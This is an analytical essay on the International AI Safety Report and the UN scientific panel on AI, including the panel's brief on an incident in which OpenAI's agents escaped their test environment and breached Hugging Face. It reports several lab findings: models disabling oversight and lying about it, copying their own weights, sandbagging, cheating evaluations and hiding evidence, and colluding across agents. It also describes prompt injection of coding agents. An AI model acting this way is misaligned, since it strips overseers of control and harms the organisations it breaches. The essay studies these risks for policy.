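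Britain has a larger role in the report than other governments do. The UK government commissioned it and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to the press release for the 2026 edition (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Staff at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, share the secretariat's work. The British state also owns the copyright. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the UK's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" was important to him. Britain could withdraw its staff, but it has no formal say over the report's wording.

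Bengio and the secretariat tried to get the panel to agree on the interim version. Members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the back, and one member did, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The writers did not need his agreement, so his dissent put no pressure on anyone, unlike the footnote that Saudi Arabia faced in Madrid. The 2025 and 2026 editions have no section for dissenting views.

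The report includes disagreement among scientists in its main text. Bengio's 2025 edition reported that some experts considered losing control of AI within several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. This is better than the IPCC's treatment of ice flow in 2007, because the alarming view stays in the text. But the reader can't tell whether "some" means two experts or forty. The 2026 edition added outside organisations' forecasts and scenarios of AI progress, but still described opinion on loss of control without numbers.

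### How three risks changed

The summaries of the three editions give different accounts of biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control:

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems pose this risk | Some ability to guide users in reproducing known weapons; one company raises its risk rating from "low" to "medium" | Several companies add safeguards because they cannot rule out that their models would help novices |
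| Cyber attack | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity; state-sponsored actors explore its use | Criminals and state-associated attackers actively use AI |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities | The same consensus, with modest progress towards the capabilities | Current systems still lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |

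The report's assessment of biological risk changed most. In 2024, the few available studies gave no clear sign that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. By 2025, a model had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cited a trial, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon.

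Researchers use such stand-ins because a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Nobody therefore knows how well the results carry over to an actual attempt, which would also require equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models.

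Much of this evidence comes from the companies being assessed. A developer may want to advertise how capable its model is, or to play down the danger, so it isn't obvious whether the evidence overstates or understates the risk. An outside panel can compare companies' claims but often can't repeat their tests.

For cyber attacks, the International AI Safety Report also cited evidence from outside the laboratory. In a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion. The report added that nobody had reported AI carrying out a complete attack in the real world without human help.

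The annual report's reassurance was out of date within four months. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN in September 2026 that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government agency in June.

The report's assessment of the risk of losing control of AI barely changed between editions, although the evidence grew. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. One model, told that certain files were its own code and weights, copied them to another server. Some scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers saw only rudimentary versions of this behaviour, in specific settings, and that the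 models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Bengio spoke more strongly in an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

The International AI Safety Report revised its assessments as evidence came in, far faster than the IPCC could. But none of these revisions required admitting a mistake, because a statement that there is "no strong evidence" of a danger can be correct when written and out of date a year later. The report has not yet had to withdraw a warning that proved wrong, which would be a harder test. All three assessments also moved towards greater concern. Elsewhere the 2026 edition is more reassuring, reporting that models fabricate information less often than before and that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment.

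### Evidence against relying on training compute

The 2026 edition also contains evidence against judging danger mainly by the size of a training run. In 2024, Bengio's interim report attributed recent progress mostly to "scaling", which means training each new model with more computation and data. Training compute for the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. By January 2025, companies were also letting finished models use more computation on each problem. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements came increasingly from this technique and from refinements after the initial training, although larger training runs still helped.

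In its section on loss of control, the International AI Safety Report argues that the danger depends on what a system can do, whether it tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people deploy it. Deployment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. For example, an agent that can rent cloud servers could try to copy itself, while a customer-service chatbot without that access could not, even if both ran on the same model.

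A regulator who accepted this would have to examine deployments as well as training runs, which would be the largest kind of revision. The report doesn't propose such a rule, because it makes no policy recommendations. It also doesn't connect the two findings. One is in the chapter on capabilities and the other is in the chapter on risks, so officials would have to work out for themselves what the two imply for a compute threshold.

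The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) had six highlights. They included deepfakes, biological misuse and cyber attacks, but not the shift away from initial training or the importance of deployment. The release also had a more striking figure than the report's own list of key developments. According to the release, AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person "multiple hours", while the list put the tasks that agents complete reliably at about half an hour. Both can be true, because a model may succeed at a long task only some of the time.

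### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench measures that don't work.

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that safeguards cost 10, that a disaster would cost 100, and that there is a 20% chance the danger is real. A government can pay for safeguards now, or wait a year for research to settle the question. If the danger is real and the government waits, there is a probability q that the disaster comes first. The expected cost of waiting is then

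0.2 × (q × 100 + (1 − q) × 10).

If q is 20%, waiting costs 5.6 on average, less than the 10 it costs to act now, so the government should wait. If q is 50%, waiting costs 11 on average, so the government should act now. The danger is equally likely in both cases, so the government can't decide from an estimate of that likelihood alone. It also needs to know how quickly the harm could follow the first clear evidence.

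All this assumes that safeguards work. If measures chosen on today's weak evidence had only an even chance of working, acting now would cost 20: 10 for the safeguards plus 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 for the disasters they failed to stop. Waiting would then cost less even with q at 50%, provided the research showed which safeguards would work.

The 2025 edition mentions a partial solution. Companies and governments were developing early-warning systems, some of which would trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appeared. This approach would avoid unnecessary measures, but it works only if tests reveal the danger. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

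Suppose that q is 20% again and that tests would miss a real danger half the time, leaving the government without safeguards. When the tests work, a real danger costs 28 on average, and when they fail it costs 100. The expected cost of waiting rises from 5.6 to

0.2 × (0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 100) = 12.8,

which makes acting now the cheaper choice if the safeguards work. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason to act earlier, even though they also leave the government with less evidence to justify it.

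The UN's AI panel made the same argument about timing in July 2026. Bengio co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua, so its agreement with the International AI Safety Report is not independent confirmation.

### Working inside the commissioners' framing

Britain promised the scientists independence, but governments had chosen the question they were to answer. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, uses the term "co-production" for the way scientific knowledge and political order shape each other. Her idea suggests that governments that convene a summit on AI safety will get a report on safety, which then gives them grounds to treat AI mainly as a safety problem. They can then come to see questions about working conditions, or about who owns the technology, as someone else's responsibility.

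The report's scope fits this account. The 2024 and 2025 editions had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. The 2026 edition has none of these and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. To justify this focus, they quote the governments' Bletchley declaration, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier. They acknowledge that the declaration also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the commissioners' text would have allowed a broader report.

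They give two other reasons for narrowing the report. The first is that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most useful there. The second is that the UN panel was going to cover the wider effects of AI, and a narrower report would complement its work. This is a sensible division of labour, but a minister who reads only one of the two reports will get a partial list of dangers. Limited evidence also doesn't fully explain which risks stayed in. The 2026 edition keeps its section on scams and fake sexual images, which it calls well documented, but drops bias, which earlier editions had also called well documented.

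A change of scope can also affect who writes the report. Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, was in the writing group in 2025 but not in 2026. She may have left for unrelated reasons, but dropping the environment section reduces the need for a specialist in the subject, and a group without one is less likely to ask for the section back.

The 2026 edition kept the section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, which discusses reliance on AI tools and the loneliness of some people who use AI companions. Critics who put present harms first therefore can't fairly claim that it deals only with catastrophes. They have a better case on corporate power, because the edition dropped the section on market concentration. Yet at its launch, Bengio told Transformer that the public and the media pay too little attention to how AI could create or preserve monopolies, or help politicians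 hold on to power.

Other critics think the report overstates the danger. Seoighe objected to its tone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." But all three editions set out the sceptics' view of loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about rapid AI progress, has been a senior adviser to each.

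The International AI Safety Report looks negative partly because its assignment was to cover only the risks of AI, and any report with that scope would look negative, however careful its findings. Bengio's 2025 edition leaves out the benefits of AI but advises policymakers to weigh them against the risks.

The framing objection is right that governments influence which dangers get examined, but it doesn't show that the findings are biased. Scientists working within the scope governments had set reported evidence on training and deployment that could make a regulator question its assumptions. They are much less likely to tell governments that a danger outside that scope matters more.

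### The country that dropped out

US officials commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The 2025 panel had members from the United States and 29 other countries. The 2026 edition lists those 29, including China, along with the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

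The Commerce Department, which had an official on the panel, did not respond to a request for comment. The American government may have disliked the content, but it was also withdrawing from international commitments in general. It refused to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris summit in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), and was leaving the IPCC by the time the report appeared.

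The American withdrawal did less damage here than at the IPCC. The AI report came out on schedule because it needed no government's signature. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon still helped to write it, and OpenAI joined the company reviewers, having not been one in 2025. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government, the only one that could regulate them at home, no longer endorses the findings. The Center for AI Safety reports that by September 2026 President Trump was telling the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI.

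### What regulators could have taken from it

The report can't have shaped how the EU's AI Act first framed the risks, because negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, five months before the report's interim version appeared. The Act's recitals already mentioned biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that copy themselves.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, was published later, in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, all of which the report covers. But Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so this overlap doesn't show that the report persuaded EU officials. An official who cites the report to support these duties lends scientific authority to a threat model that the EU already had.

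The report and the EU categorize risks differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses. They note that the AI Act uses the term for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A regulator who transferred findings from one document to the other by heading would therefore misclassify them.

Companies seem to have influenced the rules more directly. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated documents on how they would manage risks from more capable models, and a few jurisdictions began to make some of these practices legal requirements. The International AI Safety Report records this development but doesn't claim to have caused it.

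In September 2026, more than 20 countries took up one of the report's subjects by signing an open letter stating that AI must remain under human control. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution to govern it. Three editions of the report had warned of loss of control by then. But Albanese announced the attack on his government's agency at the same UN meeting, and the attack may have worried governments more than the report did.

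## The UN scientific panel on AI and its first report

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a body on AI similar to the IPCC. A month later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the same case in the Financial Times. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of proposals like these. Governments created the panel and appointed its members but, unlike with the IPCC, they have no formal say over what it publishes.

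### The case for an "IPCC for AI"

The UN secretary-general convened a temporary advisory body on AI in 2023. It spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments needed a scientific basis for it, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel in 2024, along with a policy dialogue, a network to develop countries' capacity and a global fund. The report also found that seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none. A panel set up by one of those groups would have excluded most countries.

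Copying the IPCC had drawbacks. The IPCC is slow, governments can block its summaries, and it relies on published research, whereas AI companies keep much of what they know about their most capable systems private. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on international assessments of AI risks argued that no single body could do the whole job. It favoured a broad UN process alongside a separate scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which is roughly the arrangement that now exists.

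### The fight over a government channel

Negotiators in New York had a first draft by 19 March 2025, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) took it into account in a white paper on the panel's mandate. Tony Oweke, the developing countries' negotiator, describes the main dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The global North, he says, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

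Oweke was a party to the dispute, but both sides could find support in the IPCC's history. Richer states could cite the deletions in Berlin. Developing countries could argue that they would otherwise have little chance to challenge the experts' view of the problem.

The two sides agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel, and both were also wary of the UN's own agencies. Oweke writes that these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own position.

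The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. It provides for a panel of forty experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a report every year. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs when they see a need, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not approve the reports, as the global North wanted, but developing countries gained some influence over who writes them. One co-chair has to come from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, and the selection of experts had to take account of regional balance and governments' nominations.

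Governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so they left most of them out. Oweke calls Resolution 79/325 vague and says it doesn't explain how the panel should arrive at the kind of rules that the IPCC's plenary sets.

### The appointment vote

Secretary-General António Guterres nominated 40 people, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

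The objection about authority is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers. The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No country may have more than two members. China, Germany and the United States each have two, and eight of the forty members come from African countries.

Lovelace had a better case on transparency. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN's published criteria are expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with consideration for governments' nominees. These criteria are reasonable but too broad to show why one qualified applicant was chosen over another.

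The US position had also hardened. Six months earlier, no country had asked for a vote on the resolution that created the panel. The United States was willing to oppose a text alone, because it cast the only vote against an unrelated one at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### How independent the panel is

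Members have the status of UN experts on mission, so each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. These rules protect them against a minister who tries to dictate a paragraph, but do less to limit an employer's everyday influence. The Council on Foreign Relations, which counted only American companies, found that four of the forty members have their main job at a large technology firm. Some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

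The panel's four members from industry can't outvote the other thirty-six, and its first report criticizes the industry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) complains that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluations, that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Members from industry could still steer colleagues away from a subject, which readers would find hard to detect. But they also know things about commercial AI systems that academics can't easily find out.

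The UN's role is larger than governments intended. They had been unwilling to let the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat and wanted to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The office, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other bodies. Nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the first report, and three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit it. Those three answered to the panel on content. The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

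Even so, two passages endorse the UN's own plans. The panel wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pool the resources needed to develop AI. It also described a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". The members may have reached both views on the merits, but the report was supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

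The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, for money and help in kind, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. There is no sign that any of these donors asked for changes to the text. The greater risk is probably that one will stop giving, since with so few donors the panel could easily end up as short of money as the IPCC.

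### One scientist, two assessments

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. He has less power on the panel than at the International AI Safety Report because he is one of forty members.

But the panel relies on his other report. It cites the 2026 edition as evidence that companies are better placed than outsiders to judge safety, for the evidence dilemma, and for its view that current governance instruments are insufficient. If Bengio and his colleagues were wrong about loss of control, for example, the mistake could easily appear in both reports.

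Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. This gives him a professional interest in governments taking the danger seriously, much as the members from technology companies may have an interest in the opposite. But sharing a chair makes it easier for the two bodies to divide the subject between them, as they did when the safety report narrowed its scope in 2026.

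### Forty authors and three months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety. The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. One doubtful expert therefore can't keep a finding out, which solves part of the problem that affected the IPCC's sea-level range. But readers can't tell how many of the forty members objected to any given point, such as the passage on loss of control.

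The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. The panel does this well for economics. It cites studies showing a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. It also gives forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. On loss of control, the panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but it doesn't set out the range of expert opinion. Bengio's 2025 safety report did.

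The report shows signs of haste. The disclaimer describes the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". In the executive summary, the panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The underlying chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. Delegates at an IPCC approval session spend days checking a summary against its chapters and would probably have caught these discrepancies. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts for a later stage of its work.

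None of these slips changes a main conclusion. The lack of confidence ratings is a bigger weakness, because a claim based on a single paper can look as firm as one based on dozens.

### Findings that trouble existing rules

Several of the panel's findings conflict with common ways of regulating AI:

| Common approach | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Evaluators must examine the deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users |
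| Attach duties to large training runs | Developers can adapt small open models to match the persuasiveness of leading ones |
| Put a human in charge of checking | A reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve results |
| Remove harmful content | The main causes of harm are choices about design and deployment, such as targeting and amplification |
| Let developers set their own risk thresholds | These thresholds lack standard tests and outside verification |

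The finding about deployed systems would change a regulator's work most. An AI agent that writes software, for example, reads documentation and code from many sources and can run commands on a computer. According to the panel, attackers who hid instructions in such material tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Testing only the underlying model might show that it follows hidden instructions, but not how much damage this could do, because that depends on what the agent can read and which commands it may run.

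The setting matters even when an AI system has no tools. The panel writes that "the technology is identical, but the stakes are not" when hospitals use general-purpose AI to write up notes and members of the public ask the same kind of system what their symptoms mean.

The panel also found that tests of a single agent can't detect the risks that emerge when several deployed agents interact, such as failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion.

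A regulator who took all this literally would have an enormous job. If ten models could each work with 100 sets of tools in 50 kinds of workplace, the regulator would have to examine 50,000 systems instead of ten models. Yet the panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology. One compromise would be to test each model for dangers that come with it wherever it is used, such as knowledge of how to make pathogens. The regulator would then examine only those deployments where the tools or the setting could lead to serious harm, even if the model had passed its tests. The panel doesn't discuss how to divide the work.

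The panel also did little to draw attention to its finding that the deployed system is the proper unit of evaluation. The finding is one bullet point on page 42, with a single reference, to a paper on the reliability of AI agents. The panel chose what to put in the executive summary, but neither the summary nor the press release mentions the finding. An official who read only the summary would learn that agents raise urgent questions about oversight, but not that testing the model alone is inadequate.

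Elsewhere the panel went further than its "non-prescriptive" mandate suggests. It wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. In an IPCC plenary, delegates would almost certainly have challenged such language. The panel could publish it unopposed, but a government that dislikes the advice can now object that the scientists exceeded their mandate, without discussing the evidence.

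### What the military exclusion removes

Negotiators tightened the ban on military subjects over several drafts. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly resolution, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that included a commitment to create the panel. The third revision applied the limit to the whole resolution. By 17 July 2025, the draft also applied it to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the panel quotes this wording from the final version.

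The panel thinks the ban keeps it from covering autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. That reading leaves misuse by people outside government. The panel reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

The panel can therefore ask whether a model would help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether the same model would help a state's weapons programme. When it discusses malicious use, it refers to "private actors". A regulator who based a threat model on the report would leave out states, the users with the most money, the best laboratories and the most trained staff.

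The boundary is even less clear for cyber attacks, because criminals and armies could use the same flaws. The panel describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data.

The exclusion may have been necessary for agreement, since states that are building military AI might not have let the resolution pass without a vote if it had allowed outside experts to assess their programmes. But the International AI Safety Report also leaves out military uses, so neither of the two international assessments covers them.

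### Geneva and after

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*. More than 30 of the panel's members were due to attend. On its web page for the report, the UN describes the report's purpose at the Dialogue as "providing a common scientific starting point for discussion". The Dialogue cannot regulate, and nobody there had a duty to respond to the findings. Officials also had little time before the meeting to read the 58-page report, consult their colleagues at home and decide what it meant for their own laws.

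Four months later the UN was still trying to work out what governments might do together, which the Geneva meeting had evidently not settled. Goldberg interviewed Gill for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* shortly before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that November. Gill hoped the summit would give "greater clarity" about the practical elements of a shared approach to AI risk, such as comparable tests and common terminology. He named the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, as one occasion when governments could act on such ideas.

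When asked what had prompted the Bridgetown summit, Gill pointed to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before. This suggests that governments were responding more to the incidents than to the July report. The report may still have helped them interpret the incidents, since it had already warned that existing institutions were unsuited to AI agents. The panel's first thematic brief, in September, dealt with one of the incidents.

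### Who set the agenda for the November brief

The panel's second thematic brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, appeared in the days before the Bridgetown summit. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models, known as frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists the alternatives as using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building smaller ones for particular tasks. Data offers the most scope for reuse but attracts the least investment.

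In July the panel listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Capacity-building was not on the list, but the panel left it open to additions and offered to take on new tasks set by member states.

The subject was already important to the UN. Its advisers had proposed a capacity network and a fund in 2024, and in 2025 the UN reported to the General Assembly, at the Assembly's request, on how to finance capacity-building. One of the two round tables planned for Bridgetown was about access and inclusion. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke at the summit of the UN-supported network's 27 centres and the capacity-building fund he had proposed. Gill had been arguing that AI's risks "do not arise only at the frontier", which is close to the brief's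 theme.

The timing suggests that the panel, or its secretariat, chose a subject that suited the UN's calendar and developing countries' concerns, but it doesn't show that anyone told the panel what to write about. The July report already had a section on unequal capacity, and many of the members come from countries that face the problem. The global North had kept governments out of the drafting, but developing countries' priorities could still reach the panel through its members and the host organisation.

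Some critics think these priorities reflect a particular view of AI. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and asks only how more countries can take part. In his view, poorer countries would then depend even more on the companies whose power the panel criticises. The July report gives him some support, since it listed "opening new markets for suppliers" among the benefits of wider access to computing power. But it also warned repeatedly that access alone brings little benefit and can do harm, so it did not simply promote adoption.

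The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also reports that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A model that passes its safety tests in English may therefore be unsafe elsewhere, and the panel found that countries can check this using tests written with native speakers. This extends the July finding about deployed systems to places that the regulators of frontier companies seldom examine.

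The two documents are less consistent on open models. The panel concluded in November, by Xinhua's account, that countries could "sidestep many AI risks" by building narrow systems or adapting open models to local needs, while ensuring that frontier models have effective guardrails. In July it had warned that adapting an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and that the original developer has almost no means of preventing misuse afterwards. A health ministry that adapts an open model to a local language can keep patients' data in the country, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the ministry also becomes responsible for checking that the safeguards still work, and it may have no one who can do it.

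## The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and on 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made it the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concluded that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents. This is the most direct challenge yet from an AI assessment body to how regulators first framed the risks, because many AI rules are designed to find the danger in a model before its developer releases it.

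### What the panel claimed

The United Nations press release gives the panel's definition of losing control of an autonomous AI system: people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The definition doesn't require a catastrophe. An operator who can usually but not reliably switch an agent off has already lost control by this definition. One could therefore argue that OpenAI lost control for a while that summer. The panel more cautiously calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control.

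Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that could lead there: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A misaligned system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. A conventional AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. But greater competence makes misalignment worse, according to the brief as quoted by Common Dreams, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. In OpenAI's tests, the agents set about cheating on an evaluation and hiding the evidence, though their developers had asked for neither.

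If the breach required all three conditions, removing any one would have prevented it. The environment was probably the easiest of the three to fix. The panel found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and drew an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity basics. The panel is more worried that agents may acquire their own goals from the way companies now train them, and may then break safety instructions they have understood and hide what they did. Better isolation might not contain agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

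The panel separates these possible future agents from the ones OpenAI tested. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It reports that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss such scenarios as highly unlikely, a range of opinion that its July report had left out. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticises this passage.

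### What the claim would require of regulators

A rule that requires tests before release assumes that a model can do little harm while it is still inside the company. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, OpenAI identified the models behind the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not yet released. A rule that took effect at release would have come too late for the unreleased model. Worse, the breach happened during an evaluation, which is what such a rule requires. A regulator who accepted the panel's claim would also have to set conditions for training and internal testing, such as how a company isolates its agents, who watches them and how quickly someone can stop them.

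The regulator would have to consider groups of agents as well. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), although OpenAI had meant to keep their runs separate. Some invented numbers show why testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of danger. Suppose that an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its test environment. An evaluator who runs 100 separate trials will see no escape about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. But with 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is

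1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

or about 70%. If the agents can share what they learn, the rest may follow. The calculation assumes that they search independently, and agents that help each other search might well do better.

The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A regulator that supervised only domestic developers would therefore need reports from other countries, and would have to share its own.

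Tests of models are still useful to a regulator because they measure capability, one of the three conditions. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who specialises in AI engineering, wants "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it. But supervising experiments inside a company is more intrusive than reading test results, and companies would have to show officials products they had not yet announced. The panel left that trade-off to governments. Its brief reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations, so it stayed closer to the panel's mandate than the July report had.

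Küsters had already made this claim in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, which concluded that the risk came from the scope for autonomous action that OpenAI gave the model, not from the language model itself. The panel's July report had made a similar point about testing deployed systems, but had given it little prominence. In September the panel put the shift from models to agents in the press release, where officials were much more likely to see it.

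### Speed and scrutiny

The brief came out as an "advance unedited version" about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The timing made it stand out, because heads of government were about to discuss AI and many had heard of the incident.

It also left little time for checking. In July the other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In September the detailed evidence about the breach was only weeks old, so scientists outside the panel had hardly had a chance to form a consensus on it.

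Some signs of haste are trivial, such as the panel's web page giving the brief two different titles and the press release printing one of Lu's sentences twice in the same quotation. A more serious problem is the press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which news reports repeated. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw largely from failures at one company. The panel has promised to post updated versions of the brief, but many people who saw the September headlines won't read them.

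There is still a good case for publishing early. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, and companies were disclosing further incidents within weeks. A mistake in the brief would also do limited damage, because no government has to act on it. If a panel's findings automatically changed the law, publishing an unedited text after two months would be much harder to defend.

### What one incident can show

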